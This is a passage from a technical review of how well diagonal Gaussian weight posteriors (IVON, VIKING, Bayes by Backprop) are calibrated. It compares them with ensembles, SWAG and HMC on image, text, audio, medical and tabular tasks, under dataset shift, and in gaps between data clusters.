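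The widths of the Gaussians also matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced IVON's curvature estimate with the squared minibatch gradient, the ECE rose from 0.9 to 7.0 points and the NLL from 0.219 to 0.464. With 50 images per minibatch, the squared gradient is too small an estimate of the curvature and can make the standard deviations up to seven times too wide. It also sets the step sizes of the means, so it is unclear how much of the increase in ECE and NLL came from the widths alone.

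The starting standard deviation had a similar effect. The ECE was 10.2 points for a start at 0.044, 3.9 at 0.014, 0.7 at 0.0063 and 3.3 at 0.0020, so a poor choice can leave IVON no better calibrated than SGD. The run that started at 0.13 and learned nothing had an ECE of 0.3 points, because it was right about 10% of the time and gave each class a probability of about 10%. The researchers tuned their settings only on this network and dataset, so the other eleven combinations are a fairer test.

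These results show that a diagonal Gaussian need not be badly calibrated on data like the training data, but they don't show that the one with the highest ELBO is well calibrated. IVON's final widths depend partly on their starting values, so weights that barely affect the loss end up with much narrower Gaussians than the ELBO favours. This may be part of why IVON does well.

In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) plotted the variances that IVON had learned on CIFAR-10 and found them nearly identical across the weights, which fits this explanation. They took the similarity as a sign that the approximation to the posterior is poor.

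### A Gaussian that follows the network's redundancy

Fadel and colleagues do blame the diagonal shape. They start from the fact that many settings of the weights give the same function. In the network f(x) = v · max(0, wx), for example, v = 1 and w = 1 and v = 0.5 and w = 2 give the same output for every x. The posterior therefore spreads along curves on which v falls as w rises, and a Gaussian with independent weights cannot match their shape. If the Gaussian is wide enough to cover such a curve, most of its draws change the predictions on the training data.

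VIKING, their alternative, separates the directions in weight space that leave the loss on every training example unchanged from those that alter it. It gives the first group one standard deviation, σ_ker, and the second another, σ_im. To draw a set of weights, the program

1. draws ε from N(0, 1) for every weight,
2. removes the part of ε that would change the training losses, which leaves ε_ker,
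3. sets ε_im = ε − ε_ker,
4. computes w = μ + σ_ker ε_ker + σ_im ε_im.

In the small network above, with v = w = 1 and one training example at x = 1, the loss on that example depends only on the sum v + w for small changes to the weights. If ε is 1 for v and 0.2 for w, the part that changes the sum is 0.6 for each weight, so ε_ker is 0.4 for v and −0.4 for w. With σ_ker = 0.5 and σ_im = 0.05, the weights become 1.23 and 0.83, and the output at x = 1 is 1.02, close to the original 1. With the same ε, a diagonal Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give weights of 1.5 and 1.1 and an output of 1.65.

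Two numbers describe the Gaussian's spread, but it still correlates all the weights. The second step takes the most computation, because doing it exactly requires the gradients of every training example. During training, VIKING instead keeps part of the noise from the previous training step, adds fresh noise, and removes only the part that would change the losses in the current minibatch. Fadel and colleagues found that training without the fresh noise generalised worse. Each draw still takes several backward passes.

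The experiments used small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and clothing images, a residual network with about 220,000 weights on house numbers and CIFAR-10, and a 34-layer network with 21.7 million weights on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Each result is the average of three runs. The gap in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

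| Data | NLL: point network | NLL: IVON | NLL: VIKING | Gap: point network | Gap: IVON | Gap: VIKING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 | +1.0 points | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Clothing | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 | +5.9 | +2.9 | +2.8 |
| House numbers | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 | +1.6 | −5.5 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 | +4.5 | −7.2 | +1.6 |
| Imagenette | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 | +3.1 | −2.7 | +1.9 |

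The table uses this gap because the ECE values that Fadel and colleagues report cannot be standard ECEs. Their point network for digits had 98.6% accuracy and 99.6% average confidence, so its standard ECE could be at most 1.8 points, but they report 24.7.

VIKING had better accuracy and NLL than the point network on all five datasets. IVON improved the NLL only on the two easiest datasets and was clearly underconfident on the other three. Its NLL of 0.817 on CIFAR-10 contradicts the result of Shen and colleagues, who measured 0.219 for IVON with a network of similar size.

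Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Fadel and colleagues' point network was only 82.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.9% for Shen and colleagues'. Fadel and colleagues' IVON result looks like one of Shen and colleagues' runs that started with variances that were too wide. Their last-layer Laplace baseline was 89.4% accurate, 7 points above their point network, although the method normally starts from the same trained network and barely changes its accuracy. The baselines may therefore have come from different training runs. Each team found its own method best, and neither result shows how IVON and VIKING would compare under equally careful tuning.

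### Fine-tuned language and audio models

Large models fine-tuned on small datasets are often badly overconfident, so they leave more room for improvement. For Llama-2 with low-rank adaptation, Cong and colleagues also compared IVON with other Bayesian methods, again as a test of their own group's optimiser. These are averages over six sets of commonsense questions, with three runs of each method:

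| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 76.1% | 21.8 points | 2.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.3% | 20.2 points | 2.01 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 74.7% | 15.3 points | 0.68 |
| KFAC Laplace | 75.7% | 7.3 points | 0.65 |
| SWAG | 77.2% | 8.1 points | 0.60 |
| IVON, means only | 78.9% | 17.2 points | 1.60 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 77.8% | 10.6 points | 1.11 |

IVON was the most accurate, but SWAG and KFAC Laplace gave better probabilities. Diagonal Laplace also had a lower NLL than IVON, even though its ECE was higher, which means that IVON made some very confident mistakes.

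WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing evenly between them gives an NLL of 0.69. On the small version of the dataset, AdamW had an NLL of 4.19 and IVON with ten draws had 2.25, both worse than guessing, although the two methods picked the right answer 67% and 72% of the time. KFAC Laplace had an NLL of 0.63. On the medium version, IVON's NLL was 2.16, slightly worse than AdamW's 2.03. Switching the optimiser to IVON may therefore not be enough to get good probabilities from a fine-tuned model.

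The audio evidence comes from outside IVON's team. Chen found lower calibration error on all three sets of questions, over ten runs:

| Questions | Accuracy, AdamW | ECE, AdamW | ECE, IVON means | ECE, IVON 8 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whale and dolphin calls | 88.6% | 9.7 points | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Order and timing of sounds | 67.4% | 26.2 points | 18.6 points | 15.6 points |
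| Everyday scenes | 84.2% | 12.7 points | 9.1 points | 7.9 points |

Even with eight draws, the model's confidence was off by almost 16 points on the hardest questions. AdamW was the only competitor.

The share of the improvement that comes from averaging predictions differs greatly between these studies. IVON's means alone, without averaging, gave about 22% of the reduction in ECE in Shen and colleagues' twelve image experiments, 41% on the commonsense questions and 73% on the audio questions. Chen's Gaussians were very narrow, so draws from them gave similar predictions and averaging added little.

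Averaging over weight draws can also make predictions worse. Shen and colleagues trained recurrent text classifiers with 2 million weights from scratch. On film reviews, averaging over 64 draws lowered the accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7% and raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568, worse than SGD's 0.468. On news topics, IVON reduced the ECE from SGD's 5.5 points to 1.4, and almost all of the reduction came from the means. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the ECE fell from 6.0 to 2.9 points, but the accuracy was exactly 68.54% in every run. The network had probably learned to give every sentence the same answer, which can produce a low ECE without any skill.

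### Medical images and speech

In medicine, an uncertainty estimate is usually meant to send doubtful cases to a doctor. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, tested this with a diagonal Gaussian over the weights of a network that distinguishes pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy lungs in chest X-rays. They trained it on about 40,000 images and averaged over 80 draws of the weights for each prediction.

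The researchers' main score, accuracy versus uncertainty, is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The plain diagonal Gaussian scored 0.43, Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.63, and the Gaussian scored 0.90 when trained with the researchers' own extra loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and uncertain right ones.

The score of 0.43 is poor mainly because the network was uncertain about many predictions it got right, and it does not show overconfidence. The network was 95% accurate, so at most 5% of its predictions were wrong and certain, and at least 52% were therefore right but uncertain. A doctor checking every uncertain prediction would have had to review more than half of the images only to confirm that the network was right.

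Xu and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the network trained with their extra loss, where it lowered the ECE from 0.56 to 0.39 points. They give no ECE for the plain Gaussian and used one random seed. Their X-rays of healthy lungs came from a different archive than the pneumonia and COVID-19 images, so a network could learn to recognise the archive instead of the disease. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out such effects.

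The plain Gaussian did better on the other two medical tasks, scoring 0.68 on retinal photographs of diabetic patients and 0.79 on skin lesions. The retinal experiment also varied the amount of training data. With all 2,929 training images, the average entropy was 0.34 nats for correct predictions and 0.85 for mistakes. With a quarter of the images, these averages rose to 0.56 and 1.20, as uncertainty should when data are scarce.

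*Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* compares IVON with Adam on spiking networks, whose units send a pulse when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. Both tasks involve recognising short spoken words:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken digits, 20 classes | Adam | 98.1% | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.97 points |
| | IVON, 20 draws | 99.5% | 0.023 | 0.011 | 1.03 points |
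| Spoken commands, 35 classes | Adam | 77.0% | 0.806 | 0.318 | 2.24 points |
| | IVON, 20 draws | 79.9% | 0.719 | 0.284 | 1.33 points |

On the digits, the ECE did not improve even though the NLL more than halved, because both networks were already within about a point of perfect calibration. The IVON runs also used smaller minibatches and no dropout, so the optimiser may not be the only cause of the gains.

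### How strong the baselines were

| Study | Did the researchers test their own method? | Deep ensemble | Temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, IVON | On CIFAR-10 | No |
| Cong and colleagues | Yes, IVON | No | No |
| Fadel and colleagues | Yes, a rival to IVON | Only in an appendix | Not in the main comparison |
| Chen | No | No | No |
| *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* | No | No | No |
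| Xu and colleagues | Yes, an extra loss | No | Only with the extra loss |

The lack of temperature scaling matters most where the point network was overconfident, because a single temperature corrects overconfidence. The reductions in ECE for images, commonsense questions and audio therefore overstate what the Gaussians add. The graph experiments described in the previous section applied temperature scaling to every method, and Bayes by Backprop still had a modest advantage.

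Some of IVON's other gains would probably hold up in a fairer comparison. Temperature scaling never changes a point network's accuracy, so IVON's improvements in accuracy would remain. Temperature scaling also largely preserves the ranking of a network's predictions by confidence. In Chen's experiment, IVON's gain when the model could decline to answer depends on that ranking, so this gain is better evidence of useful uncertainty than the drop in ECE.

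### Tabular data and regression

Bayes by Backprop, the older fitting method, again did badly on tabular data. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* uses it as a baseline for its own low-rank method. One task was to predict deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements per patient, with 40,406 training cases and a death rate of 8.4%. Over five runs, the NLL was 0.401 for the diagonal Gaussian fitted with Bayes by Backprop, 0.359 for SWAG, 0.300 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.284 for a single deterministic network.

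Forecasting the average death rate of 8.4% for every patient would have given an NLL of about 0.29, which is better than the diagonal Gaussian's, although the Gaussian ranked patients by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.895. The ensemble and the point network were at best barely better than the constant forecast. A likely cause is that training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which would distort every method's probabilities, but the diagonal Gaussian was affected more than the other two. It also did worse than both in a small transformer trained on film-review sentences, with an NLL of 0.552, compared with 0.490 for the point network and 0.434 for the ensemble.

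There is less evidence for regression on small tables. In earlier comparisons, probabilistic backpropagation beat Graves's variational method, and dropout with sampling beat both Vadam and plain gradient steps. The NeurIPS 2021 competition included small regression datasets, on which the organisers scored each entry by the distance between its predictive distributions and those of HMC. Shen and colleagues reran it with the published version of IVON and got a distance of 0.075 for a mixture of IVON Gaussians, compared with 0.166 for a mixture of SWAG Gaussians and 0.116 for an ensembling method. These results are evidence of closeness to the exact posterior rather than calibration, and the IVON result is for a mixture rather than a single Gaussian.

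A larger regression test in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* involved forecasting air pollution in Beijing from the previous 24 hours of weather data, with 29,213 training examples and a small recurrent network. Average errors were similar, from 10.45 for the ensemble to 10.79 for the point network, but the prediction intervals differed enormously:

| Method | Average error | Share of true values inside the interval |
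| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal Gaussian, Bayes by Backprop | 10.55 | 78.8% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 10.63 | 79.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 10.45 | 31.0% |
| SWAG | 10.54 | 97.3% |

The diagonal Gaussian covered far more of the true values than the ensemble, though fewer than the usual targets of 90% or 95%. SWAG reached its high coverage with very wide intervals, 87 units on average. The point network has no coverage figure, which suggests that the intervals included only the disagreement between sampled predictions and left out the measurement noise. An ensemble of five networks that agree closely would then have very narrow intervals, however good its forecasts were. Adding a noise variance estimated on held-out data would widen every method's intervals and would probably help the ensemble most.

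## Shifted and out-of-distribution data

A photo classifier may receive a blurred picture of a cat. The picture still has a correct label, so the network's confidence should fall as fast as its accuracy. The network may also receive a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. It can at best be more uncertain about this picture than about ordinary photographs, so that a detector can flag it. Diagonal Gaussians have a mixed record on both tasks, and deep ensembles have usually done better.

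### Corrupted images in 2019

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison, tested methods on handwritten digits rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts. A diagonal Gaussian fitted variationally with Flipout had the lowest accuracy of any method on the clean test images. Under strong shift, however, it had the best Brier score by a wide margin and was seldom wrong with high confidence.

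For CIFAR-10 they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. The diagonal Gaussian needed several changes to work on a 20-layer network. The researchers put Gaussians on only one layer in each residual branch, removed batch normalisation, switched to a different activation function, fitted the prior's width to the data and tuned the starting values carefully. These are the results over all 80 corrupted test sets:

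| Method | Median Brier score | Median ECE | ECE, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point network | 0.425 | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Point network with temperature scaling | 0.392 | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Diagonal Gaussian, last layer only | 0.431 | 13.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.363 | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 3.4 points | 17.4 points |
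| Ensemble of ten point networks | 0.299 | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

The diagonal Gaussian was clearly better than the point network. Its ECE was no better than that of temperature scaling, which needs one forward pass per prediction instead of 128, but its Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, was better. On the most damaging corruptions, only the ensemble's ECE stayed near 10 points, and most of that benefit came from the first five networks.

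Gaussian weights did worse on the larger tasks. On ImageNet, the researchers tested Gaussians only on the last layer, and the median NLL over the corrupted images was 3.50, compared with 2.91 for the point network and 2.45 for the ensemble. In a text classifier, last-layer Gaussians made more confident mistakes than the point network did.

The worst result was on Criteo, a set of 37 million online adverts labelled as clicked or not. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing random categories in each advert's description. The diagonal Gaussian had an NLL of 7.48, compared with a median of 0.79 for the point network. Its Brier score of 0.512 and ECE of 25.4 points were the same at every quartile. About a quarter of the adverts were clicked, so a network that forecast "no click" with near certainty for every advert would get an ECE of about 25 points and a Brier score of about 0.5.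 Training had probably collapsed to that forecast.

The researchers, working before IVON was introduced, concluded that the method was promising on small images but hard to get working on larger datasets and other network designs. They also warned that the ranking of methods on digits did not predict the ranking elsewhere.

### Real shifts and larger networks

Artificial corruption is a convenient substitute for the data shifts that occur in practice. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) instead used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. In the WILDS wildlife task, for example, the test photographs come from camera traps at new locations, and in the satellite task the test images come from different years than the training images.

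On five of the six WILDS tasks in the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained network and put Gaussians on the last layer only. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, in points, on the shifted test data. Two rows show only the region or group with the lowest accuracy, as the benchmark's rules specify.

| Task | Point network | Bayes by Backprop | IVON, early version | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop networks |
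| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal species, new cameras | 70.8%, 14.0 | 71.8%, 9.7 | 72.5%, 8.8 | 75.2%, 1.9 | 74.8%, 1.5 |
| Land use, worst region | 31.0%, 52.6 | 30.6%, 44.8 | 30.0%, 51.4 | 34.2%, 27.1 | 33.9%, 23.3 |
| Genetic treatments of cells, new batches | 8.3%, 26.2 | 3.8%, 4.5 | 0.3%, 0.9 | 12.2%, 7.1 | |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0%, 35.3 | 53.7%, 36.2 | 48.0%, 42.1 | 41.9%, 34.9 | 52.5%, 33.8 |

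On the animal and land-use photographs, Bayes by Backprop reduced the ECE by four to eight points at about the same accuracy, while a deep ensemble reduced it by 12 to 25 points and was more accurate. Ensembling the Bayes by Backprop networks lowered the ECE slightly further.

On the cell images, which have 1,139 classes, Bayes by Backprop was right less than half as often as the point network. Changing the prior's width or weakening the KL term did not fix this. The early IVON was right 0.3% of the time and gave correspondingly low probabilities, so its ECE of 0.9 points does not make it useful.

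The exception was text, where Bayes by Backprop gained almost 12 percentage points in accuracy on the worst group of comments, far more than the uncertainty of about three points on each figure, and was the most accurate method on product reviews. Seligmann and colleagues found that weaker weight decay did not give the point network the same gain. Last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did not match Bayes by Backprop on the reviews. Nobody has explained the gain. Bayes by Backprop was worse calibrated on the comments, with an ECE of 5.6 points averaged over all groups, compared with 1.2 for the point network at nearly the same accuracy.

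Ensembles did not help on the text tasks. The researchers suspect that the members end up in the same region of weight space because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

The sixth task was the only one with Gaussians on every weight. An 18-layer network, trained from scratch, estimates the wealth of an area in Africa from a satellite image. The coverage of its intervals, averaged over many levels, fell below the intended level by 38 percentage points for the point network, 33 for Bayes by Backprop, 28 for the deep ensemble and 21 for a relative of Bayes by Backprop that puts a mixture of several Gaussians on a low-rank part of the weights. IVON did much worse than the others at the task itself, with a correlation of 0.25 between its estimates and the true values, compared with 0.49 for the point network.

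Every method's intervals were far too narrow, partly because the researchers fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1, the value the point network had learned. That network's typical error on the shifted images was about 0.5. When the assumed noise is that small, the intervals are wide enough only if the sampled predictions differ greatly.

The IVON results need a caveat because this study used a 2020 version that often diverged and lacked the tuned starting curvature Shen and colleagues later added. That version reached 84.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas Shen and colleagues reported 92.7% for a network of the same depth.

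### How far confidence falls

Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed calibration error, which is the accuracy minus the average confidence. This makes it possible to work out how much each method's confidence fell as CIFAR-10 images got worse:

| Method | Clean images: accuracy | Clean images: confidence | Strongest corruption: accuracy | Strongest corruption: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
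| Point network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 90.6% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 94.4% | 58.4% | 85.2% |
| IVON, early version | 84.2% | 81.8% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop networks | 92.9% | 91.1% | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| HMC | 90.3% | 83.5% | 59.2% | 64.6% |

Every method's accuracy fell further than its confidence. Bayes by Backprop lost 31 points of accuracy but only 9 of confidence, which left it 27 points overconfident, compared with 22 for the point network. SWAG and HMC were closest to calibrated after the shift, partly because both had been underconfident on clean images. The HMC samples come from the 2021 run described earlier, which used no altered copies of the training images, so their accuracy is not directly comparable with that of the other methods.

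The result for Bayes by Backprop contradicts the 2019 finding that the diagonal Gaussian was much better calibrated under corruption than the point network, but the two implementations were very different. The 2023 study gave the KL term only a fifth of its normal weight, which narrows the Gaussians and makes the sampled networks agree more. The 2019 point network was also a weaker baseline because it was trained with Adam, and Shen and colleagues found that AdamW made this kind of network badly overconfident.

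Shen and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 networks on the same set of corruptions. IVON performed best on mildly corrupted images, but SWAG was clearly better on severely corrupted ones. IVON was better than ordinary SGD training at every severity.

Recent work has not changed these conclusions much. In 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on the strongest corruptions, but did not include a diagonal Gaussian. The ECE was 32.3 points for a single network, 25.1 for dropout and 20.6 for a deep ensemble, all with accuracy between 55% and 58%. The ensemble's members disagreed more on corrupted images, with mutual information rising from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176, but the rise was too small to prevent the remaining miscalibration. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard in their 2026 survey.

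### Flagging foreign images

High uncertainty on foreign images helps a detector only if uncertainty on familiar images is lower. In the 2019 comparison, the CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on photographs of house numbers, but a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on familiar images.

Shen and colleagues tested detection directly. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated its test images from house numbers and from photographs of flowers. The table gives the AUROC, with the standard deviation over five runs:

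| Method | House numbers | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 86.7 ± 1.0% | 86.3 ± 0.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 87.0 ± 0.3% | 88.2 ± 0.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 86.9 ± 0.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.0 ± 0.8% | 87.8 ± 0.9% |
| SWAG | 88.9 ± 1.1% | 89.3 ± 0.6% |
| VOGN | 89.3 ± 0.6% | 89.0 ± 0.4% |
| IVON | 89.2 ± 0.4% | 89.0 ± 0.5% |

On house numbers, Bayes by Backprop gained 0.3 points over SGD, which is well within the spread between runs. IVON gained 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 from five runs of each method, so its gain is real but small. With IVON, a random house number would still look more familiar to the network than a random CIFAR-10 image about 11% of the time, compared with 13% for SGD. The results for IVON, VOGN and SWAG are too close to rank.

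The paper also gives false-positive rates, here meaning the share of foreign images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. On house numbers, these were 17.4% for IVON, 20.7% for SGD and 24.5% for Bayes by Backprop. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's detection errors. For SGD, averaging the 5% of familiar images rejected with the 20.7% of foreign images accepted gives about 13%, but the paper reports 18.8%, so the AUROC is the safer guide.

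Changing the network can raise AUROC as much as adding Gaussians. Zamyatin and colleagues' ordinary 18-layer network had an AUROC of 89.3% on the same pair of datasets, matching IVON on the smaller network. Their confidence interval of ±2.4 points implies a standard deviation of nearly 2 points between runs, not much less than IVON's gain over SGD. Their deep ensemble reached 92.4%, and dropout, at 88.4%, was no better than the single network.

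Some detectors use no weight distribution. DUQ measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of each class, and DDU measures how dense the training data are around those features. Both need a single forward pass. Gillis and Trappenberg place them, along with a similar method called DUE, in the top tier for detecting foreign inputs. In the regret study described earlier, DDU also beat the diagonal Gaussian at detection on the study's eight small image collections. If flagging foreign inputs is the only goal, a feature-based detector is the better first choice.

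### A pixel that is always black

The exact posterior often does worse than an ordinary point network on shifted data, so the crude shape of the diagonal Gaussian may not explain these modest results. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two, using HMC samples to approximate the exact posterior. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the relation between an input and its answer does not. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, averaging over the HMC samples gave 44% accuracy and the point network gave 69%, although HMC had been more than 5 points better on clean images.

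The cause is easiest to see with a single pixel. Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₂ is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every training image, so that x₂ = 0. The weight w₂ always multiplies zero. It has no effect on the likelihood, and if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

p(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ p(D | w₁) p(w₁) p(w₂)

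The posterior of w₂ is therefore its prior. Let that be N(0, 1²), and suppose the data have narrowed w₁ to N(1, 0.1²).

For a training-like image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sum is N(1, 0.1²). If camera noise turns the corner pixel fully on, so that x₂ = 1, the variance rises to 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 and the standard deviation to 1.0. About 16% of the draws are then negative, and a ReLU would set them to zero. In the point network, weight decay pushes w₂ to zero and nothing in the data moves it away, so the sum is 1 whether the pixel is on or off.

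The noise adds up across an image. If a hundred pixels that were always black each take a brightness of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, which is much larger than a signal of size 1. Izmailov and colleagues proved that as such a pixel gets brighter, the predicted class for almost any single draw eventually depends only on the random weights and not on the rest of the image.

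The same argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. That random difference then affects the prediction for a shifted image in which the two pixels differ. Convolutional layers have the same problem with constant combinations of inputs within the small patches that their filters cover.

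Measurements on a fully connected network trained on digits were consistent with this explanation. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the first-layer weights of the HMC samples had almost exactly the same spread as the prior, while the point network's weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the HMC predictions but barely affected the point network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

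Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If a pixel was never lit in training, the network has not learned how it relates to the class, and disagreement among the draws is a fair warning of that. In the CIFAR-10 table above, HMC's confidence on the worst images was only 5 points above its accuracy, compared with 22 for the point network. But a network that ignores the noise is better for classifying noisy photographs correctly.

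### Does this apply to a diagonal Gaussian?

The expected log-likelihood does not depend on the mean and variance of w₂, the weight on the always-black pixel, so only the KL term affects them. That term is smallest when the fitted distribution of w₂ equals its prior, so the best diagonal Gaussian gives w₂ the distribution N(0, 1²), the same as the exact posterior.

The result is different for the two equal pixels. Suppose the data leave the sum w₁ + w₂ with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the difference keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The weights then have a very strong correlation under the exact posterior, which a diagonal Gaussian cannot represent. The diagonal Gaussian closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 1.41. For a shifted image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ =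 0, the unit's sum has a standard deviation of 0.71 under the exact posterior and 0.10 under the diagonal Gaussian.

The diagonal Gaussian's narrowness protects it here. But it also makes the sampled networks agree on images that the training data give no information about, so disagreement between them can't serve as a warning. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a Gaussian with full correlations would match the prior in directions the training data don't constrain and would lose that protection, so a more faithful approximation can be less accurate under shift.

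They tested this with a fully connected network of two layers of 256 units, trained on clean handwritten digits. These are the accuracies on clean and corrupted test images:

| Test images | Point network | Diagonal Gaussian | HMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
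| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Averaged over the six corruptions, the diagonal Gaussian was 67% accurate, the point network 65% and HMC 53%. The diagonal Gaussian was at least as accurate as HMC on every corruption, which agrees with the theory. Under Gaussian noise it was 8 percentage points less accurate than the point network, as expected if the weights on always-black pixels add further noise.

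The brightness row fits less well, because there the diagonal Gaussian beat the point network by 18 points. Brightening an image raises the value of every black pixel at once, so a diagonal Gaussian with prior-width weights on those pixels should have failed much as HMC did.

A possible explanation is that the weights on black pixels never reached the prior during training. Their standard deviations usually start small, and only the KL term widens them. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, going from 0.01 to a prior width of 1 takes about 51,000 steps. IVON is even slower. In the CIFAR-10 settings described earlier, it leaves a weight with zero curvature at a standard deviation of about 0.017 instead of the prior's 0.32, so an unfamiliar pixel would add about nineteen times less noise than theory predicts. If this explanation is right, the robustness of a diagonal Gaussian depends partly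 on stopping before the ELBO reaches its maximum, and training longer could make the network worse on corrupted images. None of these studies tested this.

### Remedies

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs do not vary. For the weights leading into each first-layer unit it is

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. They call it EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". It uses the inputs but not their labels. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the weight w₂ on the black pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01, and lighting the pixel raises the standard deviation of the unit's sum only from 0.1000 to 0.1005.

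In their HMC experiments, this prior improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected digit network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, making both competitive with deep ensembles. The gains were largest for noise and for images from a different dataset. However, HMC still did worse than the point network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. A convolutional digit network improved little until the researchers added a second prior, which limits the sum of the weights in each filter.

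Other priors and settings helped less. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not solve the problem. Cold posteriors at T = 0.01 improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on brightened and striped digits, and average accuracy over all corruptions hardly changed.

A diagonal Gaussian allows a simpler version of the EmpCov prior. The black-pixel failure involves one weight at a time, so each first-layer weight can keep an independent prior, with variance equal to ε plus α times the variance of its input. It is even simpler to delete inputs that never vary in the training data, or to fix their weights at zero. These changes don't solve the same problem in deeper layers. If a hidden unit outputs zero on all the training data, the weights leading out of it also stay at the prior, and they will affect the prediction when a shifted input switches the unit on.

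## Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Some inputs fall in a gap between clusters of training data. For example, if a sensor was calibrated only in winter and summer, its spring readings may fall in such a gap. Predictions from the exact posterior are usually uncertain there, but those from a diagonal Gaussian are often as confident as they are on the training data.

### The gap test

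The test takes a few minutes on a network with one input. The training data form two clusters with empty space between them. After fitting the network, one draws a few hundred sets of weights and plots the mean and standard deviation of the output along the whole line. The standard deviation should leave out measurement noise, which is the same everywhere and can hide the difference in uncertainty between the gap and the clusters.

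*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) describes an easily reproduced dataset of 750 points with x between −2 and −1.4 and 750 with x between 1.0 and 1.8, where y = sin(4(x − 4.3)) plus noise of standard deviation 0.05. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in the middle, so the error bars should be narrow at the clusters and wide between them.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in a short workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. HMC gave the expected pattern, with wider error bars in the gap than at the data. The diagonal Gaussian, fitted by maximising the ELBO, had error bars of about the same size in both places. A Gaussian with all correlations had wider error bars in the gap, but was slightly too uncertain at the data. HMC used the same kind of network, so the diagonal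 Gaussian's narrow error bars in the gap came from the approximation rather than the model.

A network with two hidden units shows the cause. Let

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x)

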